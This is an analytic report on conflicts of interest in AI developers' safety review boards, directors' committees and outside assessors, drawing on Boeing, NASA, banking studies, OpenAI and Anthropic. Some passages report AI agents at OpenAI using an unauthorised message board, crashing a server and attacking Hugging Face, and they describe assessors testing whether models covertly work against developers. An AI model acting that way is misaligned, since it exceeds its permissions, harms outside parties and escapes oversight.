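Boeing also separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and the business units in 2021, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral party to whom unit members could take their concerns. The new law had ordered an independent review. A panel drawn from NASA, airlines, unions, universities, other manufacturers and the FAA spent a year on it, conducted more than 250 interviews, and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

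The panel concluded that the new structure had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but not eliminated them, particularly in decisions about salaries and furloughs. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so the change existed only "on paper". The written procedures still described the old organisation. A supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Some unit members said their managers had begun to treat them differently or had given them assignments they hadn't asked for.

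The organisation chart may not show who has power over a safety review board's members. The security member could get a new manager in the safety unit and gain almost no protection if the product executive still writes the member's spring performance review.

Independence also had a drawback at Boeing. Some employees hesitated to discuss compliance with unit members because a heated conversation could look like interference. A board could easily have the same problem. If every conversation between an engineer and an insider on the board counts as lobbying, the insider will stop hearing what colleagues know, which was a reason to appoint an insider.

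The management of the 737 MAX suggests another drawback. No engineers reported directly to Michael Teal, the project's chief engineer. They reported to the heads of their specialties, which should have given them some protection from pressure to meet the project's schedule. But Teal told House Transportation Committee staff that when he approved the aircraft's new flight-control software, he did not know that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. The committee thought this structure had weakened both oversight and accountability. People who don't answer to the project's leader also need a reliable way to tell the leader what they know.

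The effect of the reforms is hard to judge. Boeing supplied no measurements of it when the panel asked. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), and Senator Cantwell said in a statement for a 2024 hearing, published by her office (2024), that interference was still occurring.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said that during those months a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. By then the law, the new reporting lines and the ombudsperson had been in place for more than a year. The incident shows that the three reforms together did not stop such pressure, though they may have made it less common.

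Boeing's unit members had better protection than any AI developer's board is known to have. They acted for a regulator and usually checked an aircraft against written standards. A board member who calls safeguards inadequate has no regulator's backing and is making a judgement that is easier to dispute.

### Rank, money and the power to waive a rule

A new reporting line helps less if it leads to someone without influence. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined the influence of risk officers in large American banking groups. Their index covered whether a group had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and one of the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

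Groups that scored higher before the financial crisis had less tail risk (exposure to rare but very large losses), fewer bad loans and better results during the crisis. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most governance rules because it covers what happened to the banks, not only what people said about them. But risk officers were not assigned to banks at random. Cautious directors might both pay a risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the salary would reflect their caution rather than cause it. The index also combines several features, so it doesn't show whether a developer would gain more from promoting its head of safety or from holding more committee meetings.

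Banks also learn about bad loans within a few years and bear much of the loss themselves. An AI developer may release dozens of models before one causes severe harm, mostly to other people, so the study gives only moderate support for making the head of safety as senior as the head of product. Paying that person mainly in company shares would undo some of the benefit.

Funding reviewers separately from the project they review can also protect their advice. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in its 2003 report that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when the usual requirement is to prove that it is safe.

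The accident board objected that the shuttle program controlled the schedule, the budget and the technical requirements, and could waive those requirements itself. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would control the technical requirements and grant waivers. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

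A developer could copy the part about waivers. Suppose its rules require a retest whenever testers get around a safeguard. To launch in ten days, the product unit in the five-member example would then need a waiver from people who had no launch date to meet. If they did nothing, the launch would wait. This protects against a bypass as well as a biased vote, because the product unit would no longer have permission to launch if it went ahead without the reviewers.

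The accident board's case for such an authority rests on one disaster and on comparisons with organisations that had better safety records, such as the US Navy's nuclear reactor program. Nobody has measured how many accidents such an authority prevents. It takes money and time, and engineers who never work on the project may gradually come to know the hardware less well. NASA's headquarters oversaw the shuttle program and could fund an authority to challenge it. But in an AI developer, the chief executive oversees both product and safety, so only the directors could give such an authority money and powers that the chief executive could not withdraw.

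### What happens when advisers declare a conflict

Declaring ties is much easier. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether it can do harm. They asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in several jars, which they could see only briefly and from a distance. Each volunteer received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jars more closely. The volunteers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the volunteer was accurate, and others when the volunteer guessed high.

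Advisers who were rewarded when estimators guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average. Those who were rewarded when estimators guessed high suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 if they did. Estimators discounted advice from an adviser with a disclosed conflict, but not by enough. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who weren't told about the conflict.

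Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, just as an adviser in the theory of cheap talk keeps lowering the number as the listener learns to correct it. They may also feel entitled to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. A product member who begins with "you all know where I sit" may sincerely feel that the rest of the speech can be a sales pitch.

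The effect may not be the same size on a board, because the volunteers were strangers with no reputation to protect, while board members meet regularly. Everyone on the board also knows that the product member comes from product, so declaring it adds little. Declarations are more useful for ties that others can't see, such as a legal member's application for a job in the product unit or a security member's summer spent helping to train the model.

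A disclosure rule can change advisers' behaviour before they have anything to declare. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein ran three experiments in which advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest. More advisers avoided one when they had to disclose conflicts, or could volunteer that they had none, apparently because they disliked looking biased.

Board members can avoid some conflicts, though not the one that comes from having a home unit. A member can turn down a bonus that depends on the launch date, and a researcher can decline to review a model they led. A developer that wants members to avoid such conflicts should ask for declarations when it assigns them to a review, while they can still decline, rather than at the start of the meeting. However, members can declare only the ties they recognise, and a form that covers only shares and outside jobs would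 miss most conflicts of loyalty.

### Recusal and lost expertise

Schuett and colleagues would require board members to abstain whenever they have a conflict of interest. If the five-member board applied this rule strictly, every member would have to abstain, because all five have a conflict.

A narrower rule might exclude only the product and research members, who have the most direct ties to the model but may also understand it best. Suppose each of them judges 90% of models correctly, whether safe or unsafe, while each of the other three members judges 60% correctly. Suppose also that all five form their views independently and decide by majority.

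| What the product and research members do | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Vote candidly | 88% | 88% |
| Drop half of their objections | 58% | 91% |
| Recuse themselves | 65% | 65% |

If the two insiders suppress half of their objections, recusing them helps the board stop slightly more unsafe models, but it also holds back many more safe ones. Recusal stops more unsafe models only if the insiders suppress more than about 39% of their objections. Whether it is a good idea therefore depends on how biased the insiders are and how much the other members know, and a company is unlikely to know either precisely.

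One compromise is to have the insiders answer questions, then leave before the discussion and the vote. If their answers raised the other members' accuracy from 60% to 75%, a board of three would stop 84% of unsafe models and clear 84% of safe ones. That is close to the result with two candid insiders, although slanted answers would reduce the gain. The developer could also fill the research seat with someone who knows the methods but worked on a different model.

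Vote-counting rules can cancel the benefit of recusal. In the earlier example, each member is right 70% of the time. If a recommendation to hold a model needs a majority of all five seats and two members recuse themselves, the remaining three must be unanimous, and the board stops only 34% of unsafe models. The result would be the same if the other two had stayed and voted to launch. If the rule instead requires a majority of the members present, the board stops 78%.

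Sometimes it makes more sense to exclude a manager from decisions about a board member than to exclude the member from a review. The panel that reviewed Boeing recommended considering whether to remove people from outside the unit, including leadership, from the annual audit of engineers' work for the FAA. Engineers would keep doing the work they understand, and someone who might punish them would have one less chance to do so. In the five-member example, the product executive could withdraw from the security member's promotion decision.

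### Balanced seats and protected terms

A developer can also choose members with opposing loyalties. In theory, advisers with opposite biases tell an executive more than advisers who share a bias, provided the biases are small. If the biases are large, a balanced board may be little better than one person. On a board of five, if two members always vote to launch and two always vote to hold, the fifth decides alone, so the board is right only as often as that member, 70% of the time.

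Reserved seats may also make members more partisan. A researcher who joins the board as an expert might, after a year in "the research seat", feel obliged to win something for research. The company also has to guess in advance which way each person leans, although the same person may lean different ways on different questions.

Fixed terms address a different problem, members' fear of losing their seats. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms and can renew twice. Schuett and colleagues suggest that removing a member of an ethics board should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that nobody should be able to remove a member for a substantive decision. They also note that a board is more independent if it appoints its own future members. These arguments rest on reasoning about board design and don't compare how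 members behave under different terms.

A renewable term still gives the legal member a reason to please whoever decides on renewal, which a single five-year term would remove. If one of the five seats became vacant each year, a chief executive who disliked the board's advice would need three years to appoint a majority, compared with one year if all terms lasted a year. During those three years, the company might launch a dozen models under the old majority.

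If review board members are hard to remove, the company is stuck with a poor choice for longer. A biologist who was the right appointment two years ago may not be much help if the main danger is now hacking, and a board that picks its own successors may pick friends. The company therefore still has to be able to remove members for incompetence or a serious breach of confidentiality. Leadership could use those grounds as a pretext, but requiring the directors to approve each removal would make that harder.

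Protecting a member's board seat also does not protect their ordinary job. The legal member could be guaranteed a seat until 2031 and still get a worse office, a smaller team and no promotion.

### Ratings, dissents and assigned critics

A chair with strong opinions can influence other members without threatening anyone. A simple way to limit this is for each member to privately write down a risk rating and a preferred response before hearing anyone else's view. In the earlier example of a dominant chair who always favoured launching, these private ratings would raise the share of unsafe models that the board stopped from 13% back to 65%, if members voted according to their ratings.

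The ratings also help quiet members speak up. It is easier for the security member to say "three of us rated this as serious" than to be the first to raise the subject. But if the form shows who filled it in and the product executive can read it, the security member may be afraid to write "serious" and put "moderate" instead.

Hiding members' names from the executive would help with that, but the executive then couldn't allow for each member's leanings. With only five members, the executive could often guess who gave each rating anyway. One possibility is to give the named ratings to the directors and show the executive only the spread of the ratings.

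A written dissent goes further, because it leaves a record that the chief executive can't easily misreport. The Boeing panel recommended a similar record for pilots' concerns, after some interviewees said that whether pilots got a hearing depended on who held the executive posts. The panel wanted Boeing to record every flight-safety concern from its flight and test crews, acknowledge it formally, and have a manager at the right level reply in good time. The FAA could then ask for the whole exchange.

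An AI developer could send dissents from its safety board directly to the company's directors, but it would need some way to limit them. If five members are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, they all agree on only 17% of launches. The directors would then receive a dissent on about five launches out of six, and would soon start skimming them. The safety board might instead forward a dissent only when its author considers the remaining risk severe, and forward all dissents when the chief executive overrides the safety board.

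An executive should also have to meet with the dissenting board member before overriding the board's advice. FAA staff told the panel that Boeing had sometimes reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled unit members and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed question. Even a one-hour meeting would ensure that the executive hears the objection from the person who understands it.

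Some organisations try to guarantee an objection by assigning a devil's advocate to argue against the group. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with a devil's advocate. This held for all three versions of the role they tested, including one in which the group knew that the advocate personally agreed with the assigned position.

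The groups in this experiment were not deciding whether to release a dangerous product, and a role-player in a laboratory has no staff or time to investigate. An assigned critic with a week, two engineers and access to the model might find a real flaw, whatever they privately believe. But the result suggests that a board with a worried member should protect that member before it appoints someone else to argue against the launch. An assigned critic is more useful when all five members are comfortable with launching, because there is no sincere dissent to protect. The danger is that the board hears the critic, feels it has considered the other side, and launches with more confidence than before.

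### Internal audit

Somebody has to check that these rules are followed, for example that the ratings arrive before the discussion and that the new manager meets the security member. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that this should be the job of internal audit, which has to be independent of senior management.

A chief risk officer tells the directors how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that estimate. Non-executive directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise, so Schuett thinks they need their own source of information.

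At an AI developer, the auditors could begin by examining how the company decides which tests to run. The people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who build it, so auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that look slanted. They could also interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company really follows its safety framework or only completes the required formalities. Employees who fear their managers could take concerns to the auditors, who could pass them on to the directors.

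Auditors could also test members' loyalty by comparing their private ratings with their final votes, which outsiders can't do. A five-member board that reviews six launches a year would produce only 30 ratings annually, so a pattern might take about three years to appear.

In the studies Schuett cites from other industries, internal audit is associated with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But that may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors, and checking a payment is easier than checking a judgement about what a model might do. When he wrote, no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, so there was no track record in the AI industry itself.

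Schuett also names several weaknesses of internal audit. Audits annoy people and slow decisions down, and he thinks an audit of GPT-4's risk assessment might have delayed the release by weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent in theory. Few people know both AI and auditing, and a team that can't tell a sound test from a weak one will report favorably on both. He still concludes that developers should have internal audit, complemented by outside auditors.

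The auditors can also develop conflicts of loyalty. Someone who spent five years in the research unit before joining the audit team may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues, or may hope to go back. If the directors decide the chief auditor's pay and dismissal, the chief executive has one less way to influence the team, but auditors may still be influenced by their friendships in the research unit.

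### The five-member board with new rules

Return to the model that is due to launch in ten days, with the same evidence and the same five people.

Before the members open the reports, the developer should have them declare their ties and have the research member give up the vote on this model to a researcher who worked on a different one. The research member should stay available to explain the hacking test. By then, the developer should also replace the product executive in the security member's promotion decision with an executive who doesn't depend on the launch, and give the legal member a fixed term that will outlast this decision by several years.

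| Member | Main distortion | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Wants to keep the launch date | Keeps the vote, with a declared tie | May argue harder after declaring it |
| Research | Reads the test in the model's favour | Explains the test but does not vote | May slant the explanation |
| Safety | Defends the team's own safeguard | Engineers from another team assess the safeguard | May still trust the team's other work |
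| Security | Fears for the promotion | A different executive decides it | Colleagues in product may still resent an objection |
| Legal | Wants another term | A fixed term with protection from removal | Ordinary job remains exposed |

On the second day, the four remaining members and the replacement researcher write down their ratings before anyone speaks. The product member wants to launch and the safety member wants a limited release. The security and legal members and the new researcher want the three-week retest, which gives it a majority. Under the old rules, the security member might have said nothing, the legal member might have waited for a hint from the chief executive, and the research member would have sided with the product member. The chair asks for everyone else's views before giving their own.

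The product member may still be right that customers could safely use a limited release while the retest runs, and members should test that idea properly in discussion. If the product and safety members persuade one of the others, the record will show who changed their mind and which argument persuaded them. Auditors can later check whether the argument was sound.

If the review board recommends a retest and the chief executive wants to launch anyway, the executive must first meet the members who object. The directors then receive those members' reasons and the vote before the launch. This gives the directors perhaps two or three days to act, so the rule does little good if they can't meet at short notice.

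The replacement researcher will need some of the ten days to understand the model, and the engineers who assess the safeguard will have to put aside their own work. Written ratings are the easiest change to make because they take less than an hour, but the security member has little reason to write an honest one until the product executive gives up control of the promotion.

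## Oversight by directors and outside assessors

Directors and outside assessors have no home unit or promotion prospects inside the company, so they don't have the security member's reason to keep quiet. But they learn most of what they know about a model from the people they are supposed to check, and they can have conflicting loyalties too. In the five-member example, sending the dissents to the directors helps only if the directors understand them and are free to act on them.

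### How the Safety and Security Committee changed

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 with many of the same conflicts as the five-member board. According to OpenAI (2024), it included four directors, among them the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating the company's safety processes, many of which those five employees ran. After Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June, six of the ten members worked for OpenAI.

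The committee could only make recommendations to the full board of directors. The insiders knew the processes better than anyone, but they could have explained them to the committee without being members.

In September 2024 OpenAI removed all six employees from its safety committee. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee, together with the full board, gained authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

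The executives had left the committee, but they still briefed it on the safety tests for major releases. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams. That gives the directors a second source of information, though an engineer whose manager is in the room may be as guarded as the security member.

### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public.

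One concession addresses conflicts of interest by barring the company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety or security. They may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions and can require safeguards or halt a release.

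OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security decision, so outsiders can't tell how far the SSC's power extends. For example, the flattering version of GPT-4o encouraged impulsive actions, which could be treated as a product problem or as a danger to vulnerable users. An executive who wanted to avoid the SSC would have a reason to call it a product problem.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. As Foundation directors, they were judging decisions they were responsible for as company directors. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but its own directors would mostly be removing themselves.

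The attorneys general tried to limit this problem. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their duties to each, and the Foundation had until late October 2026 to have a second director who sat only on its own board. The two directors it had added by September, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. They also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, so they could have an interest in getting new models promptly.

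Even a director who serves only the Foundation may feel some pressure, because the Foundation owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion. If a delay reduced the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would have about $2 billion less for its charitable work. The rule against considering stockholders' interests appears to bar directors from weighing this loss, since the Foundation is itself a stockholder, but a director who cares about the charitable work could still find the loss hard to ignore.

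### What the committee has done and what it knows

Kolter testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice. He said that its requests for more information had held up other releases and that nobody had resisted its use of its authority. There is no comparable public evidence that OpenAI's leadership has accepted unwelcome advice from the SAG.

However, Kolter was describing his own committee, and it is not publicly known which models were delayed or for how long. His description would fit an afternoon's delay to find a missing test result as well as a delay of a month. The lack of resistance could mean that leadership respects the committee, or that the committee has asked for little.

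The SSC's members serve part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to work on grants. Without staff, the directors can ask for more data but have little time to check it themselves.

The months before the attack on Hugging Face show how much the directors might miss. AI agents at OpenAI had been using an unauthorised message board since 12 May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. Three days later the company resumed its cyber tests, and the attack began within the week.

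Not For Private Gain does not establish whether anyone told the SSC about these events before the attack, and OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee the investigation. The people best placed to alert the directors were those running the tests and responding to the incidents. A warning from them would have invited questions about why the tests were continuing.

The committee faced a different problem with GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating for hacking ability. OpenAI was meant to add safeguards for Critical models to its *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached that level, but it gave Astra the rating without publishing an update. It did introduce protections for Astra, including isolated test environments and extra monitoring. Directors had no published standard for judging whether these protections were sufficient, and would have had to rely heavily on the judgement of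 the people who chose them.

### Paul Christiano and Anthropic's trust

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so he is not responsible for that board's decisions. His appointment appears to give the Foundation the second independent director that the attorneys general required.

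Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He can probably judge for himself whether a near-miss on a hacking test matters, which makes the SSC less dependent on briefings. He may also have friends among the people he oversees and some attachment to methods he helped create.

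He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. He will recuse himself from all model evaluations there and from anything else related to OpenAI. This prevents his loyalty to OpenAI from influencing the government's tests, but the government also loses his advice on evaluating other companies' models.

Christiano was once a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and the company designed it to elect a majority eventually. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. A director they elect has less reason to please investors or the chief executive than one who owes the seat to them.

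The trust's main power is appointing directors, so it acts slowly. It could replace a director who had approved a reckless launch, but the model would already be in use by then, whereas the SSC can intervene before a launch. However, the trustees are separate from the directors they choose, while most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, so the trust is not fully protected from the investors it is meant to balance.

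In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) argue that the law should require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board of directors. This would stop a company from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient. But the requirement would not make the members independent, because a startup's investors commonly hold board seats and can help hire and fire its managers. A committee of those directors could have no loyalty to the research unit and still have a strong financial interest in the launch.

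### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is someone from an outside organisation who works inside a developer to examine its models and safety claims. OpenAI already used outside testers, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described them as a protection against blind spots. But when the nonprofit METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results.

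On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations. The table combines details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
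| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment depends on further agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; public findings on released models only |

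None of the four has been asked to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. Their work could reveal that the SAG received weak evidence, but probably not that a member softened a rating or that an executive ignored the group. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, may come closer to detecting such problems because it is due to include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which is where a board's advice matters.

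Transluce will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. It can ask for more during the work, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Afterward, Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

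Publishing the refusals, like keeping a register of required tests, shows readers which records are missing. OpenAI may have a good reason for a refusal, such as security, but it would be under some pressure to give that reason.

### Interviews and redactions

Access to employees is more restricted. Apollo may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

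The restriction matters most when few people know about a problem. Suppose two of 200 employees know about a serious fault and OpenAI approves 20 names at random. The list would include at least one of the two only 19% of the time. Managers choosing the list could do better if they picked the people with the most relevant knowledge, or worse if they avoided known critics. If staff could approach the assessors in private, the two employees could speak to them without being on a list.

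A conversation that managers know about does little to protect the security member in the five-member example. An executive who controls the member's promotion could guess, even without a transcript, why the member had asked to speak to Apollo.

Apollo and Transluce can publish their reports, but OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information first. Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. However, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is the sort of model that attacked Hugging Face.

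Transluce will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes about access or publication directly to the committee. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because the directors will hear from people who have examined the models and do not report to the chief executive. The directors will still need enough time and technical help to act on what they hear.

The SSC should receive urgent findings at the same time as management does. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit. But if the assessors wait until the repair is finished before telling the directors, the company may have launched the model by then.

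### The promise of employee-like access

Altman had promised more than this in September 2026, when he pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after Anthropic had made a similar commitment. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

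The scope of METR's work is also smaller than METR wanted. thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to study the company's internal incidents. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

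OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen as the most important for checking current safety claims. A spokesperson added that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Both sides can be right about the access itself, because an assessor can see very sensitive material without seeing much of the company. But OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to play down its own project, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

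The programme is still an improvement on earlier arrangements. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo's four months should let people read more of the evidence themselves.

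### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the terms.

| Matter | Apollo Research or Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
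|---|---|---|
| Internal tools | Selected models, tests and records | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use |
| Employees | Apollo speaks mainly to people OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
| Publication | OpenAI sees the report first and may ask for redactions | No prior approval |
| Redactions | Confidential information in general | A few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture |
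| Explaining redactions | Allowed | Allowed |

The difference in redactions could be important because almost everything an assessor learns inside a company is confidential. A company allowed to redact confidential information therefore has more room to argue for a removal than one limited to a short list of categories. If METR found that Anthropic's safety officer had ignored a warning, for example, Anthropic would struggle to describe that finding as customer data or model architecture.

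METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic therefore still decides which evaluators can criticise it freely, although METR's freedom to do so would make it harder to hide a problem METR had noticed.

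METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, but its new access was only beginning in October. The terms are good evidence that Anthropic is willing to be examined, but they don't yet show how it will react to a damaging report just before an important launch.

OpenAI has one legitimate reason to be more restrictive. METR now works inside two competing companies, and an evaluator who can read everything at one could accidentally reveal its secrets to the other. Separate teams and a ban on discussing trade secrets would reduce that risk without limiting which employees each team could meet.

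### The assessors' own loyalties

Outside assessors depend on the company for access. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce and covers only computing, equipment and workspace, so Transluce has no fee to lose. But Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment in 2027, and OpenAI will decide how much access to allow. The legal member who wants another term depends on the company in a similar way.

Goodfire could have a larger conflict. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests independence, but Goodfire might still be for sale, which would give it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI's own researchers are also Goodfire's main audience, so its work looks more like technical help than an audit.

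Assessors who share an office with a developer's staff for months can gain some of an insider's knowledge and some of an insider's reluctance to criticise colleagues. UA.News notes that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, who have government authority, METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

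*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine, and that people who move between auditor and client, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period. A cooling-off period makes it less likely that someone will judge the work of recent colleagues, or go easy on a company that might soon hire them. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, had moved from Apollo to OpenAI, which Apollo now assesses.

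Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That is stricter than requiring them to disclose it, and the experiments on disclosure suggest that the difference matters, because advisers who had declared a conflict gave more biased advice. OpenAI has adopted protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its four assessors, and it can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts. However, a company could also use such screening to reject an effective critic.

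Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Shopping around could work even if every auditor were honest. If each of three auditors had a 20% chance of wrongly approving a weak safeguard, and their mistakes were independent, a company that could sound out all three and hire the most lenient would get its approval 49% of the time.

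The conflict created by payment is harder to fix, because a company that pays its auditor can stop paying. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. They also recommend that auditors review governance records, interview staff, and study how a company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. Such an audit could examine the SAG, including whether its members disclosed their ties and whether leadership accurately reported their advice. Full reports would go to the directors and executives, and sometimes to regulators.

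Several of the proposal's contributors have a conflict of interest because they work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. At the highest of the proposal's four levels of assurance, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the proposal, the top two levels are not yet possible because they need technical and organisational advances, so directors who receive a reassuring report can't yet be certain that nobody misled the assessors.

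### Voluntary commitments and legal duties

Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Since OpenAI already had the SSC, the accord probably changes more at companies whose directors had no such committee, but it does little to protect the members of an internal safety review board.

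The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to dealing with conflicts of loyalty. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories agree to assign clear responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them and checking that the management works. They also agree to promote a healthy risk culture. Under the code, one sign of such a culture is that risk assessors have enough independence and the right incentives to work without bias.

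A developer would have trouble reconciling that with letting a product executive control the security member's promotion. But the code has no detailed rules on who may sit on an internal board or when a member must withdraw. It asks for independent outside evaluations of models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Signatories should tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against people who report concerns to the authorities.

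California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance and their use of outside assessors. It does not require an internal board or an independent audit, so the state can enforce little about a board beyond what the company has promised.

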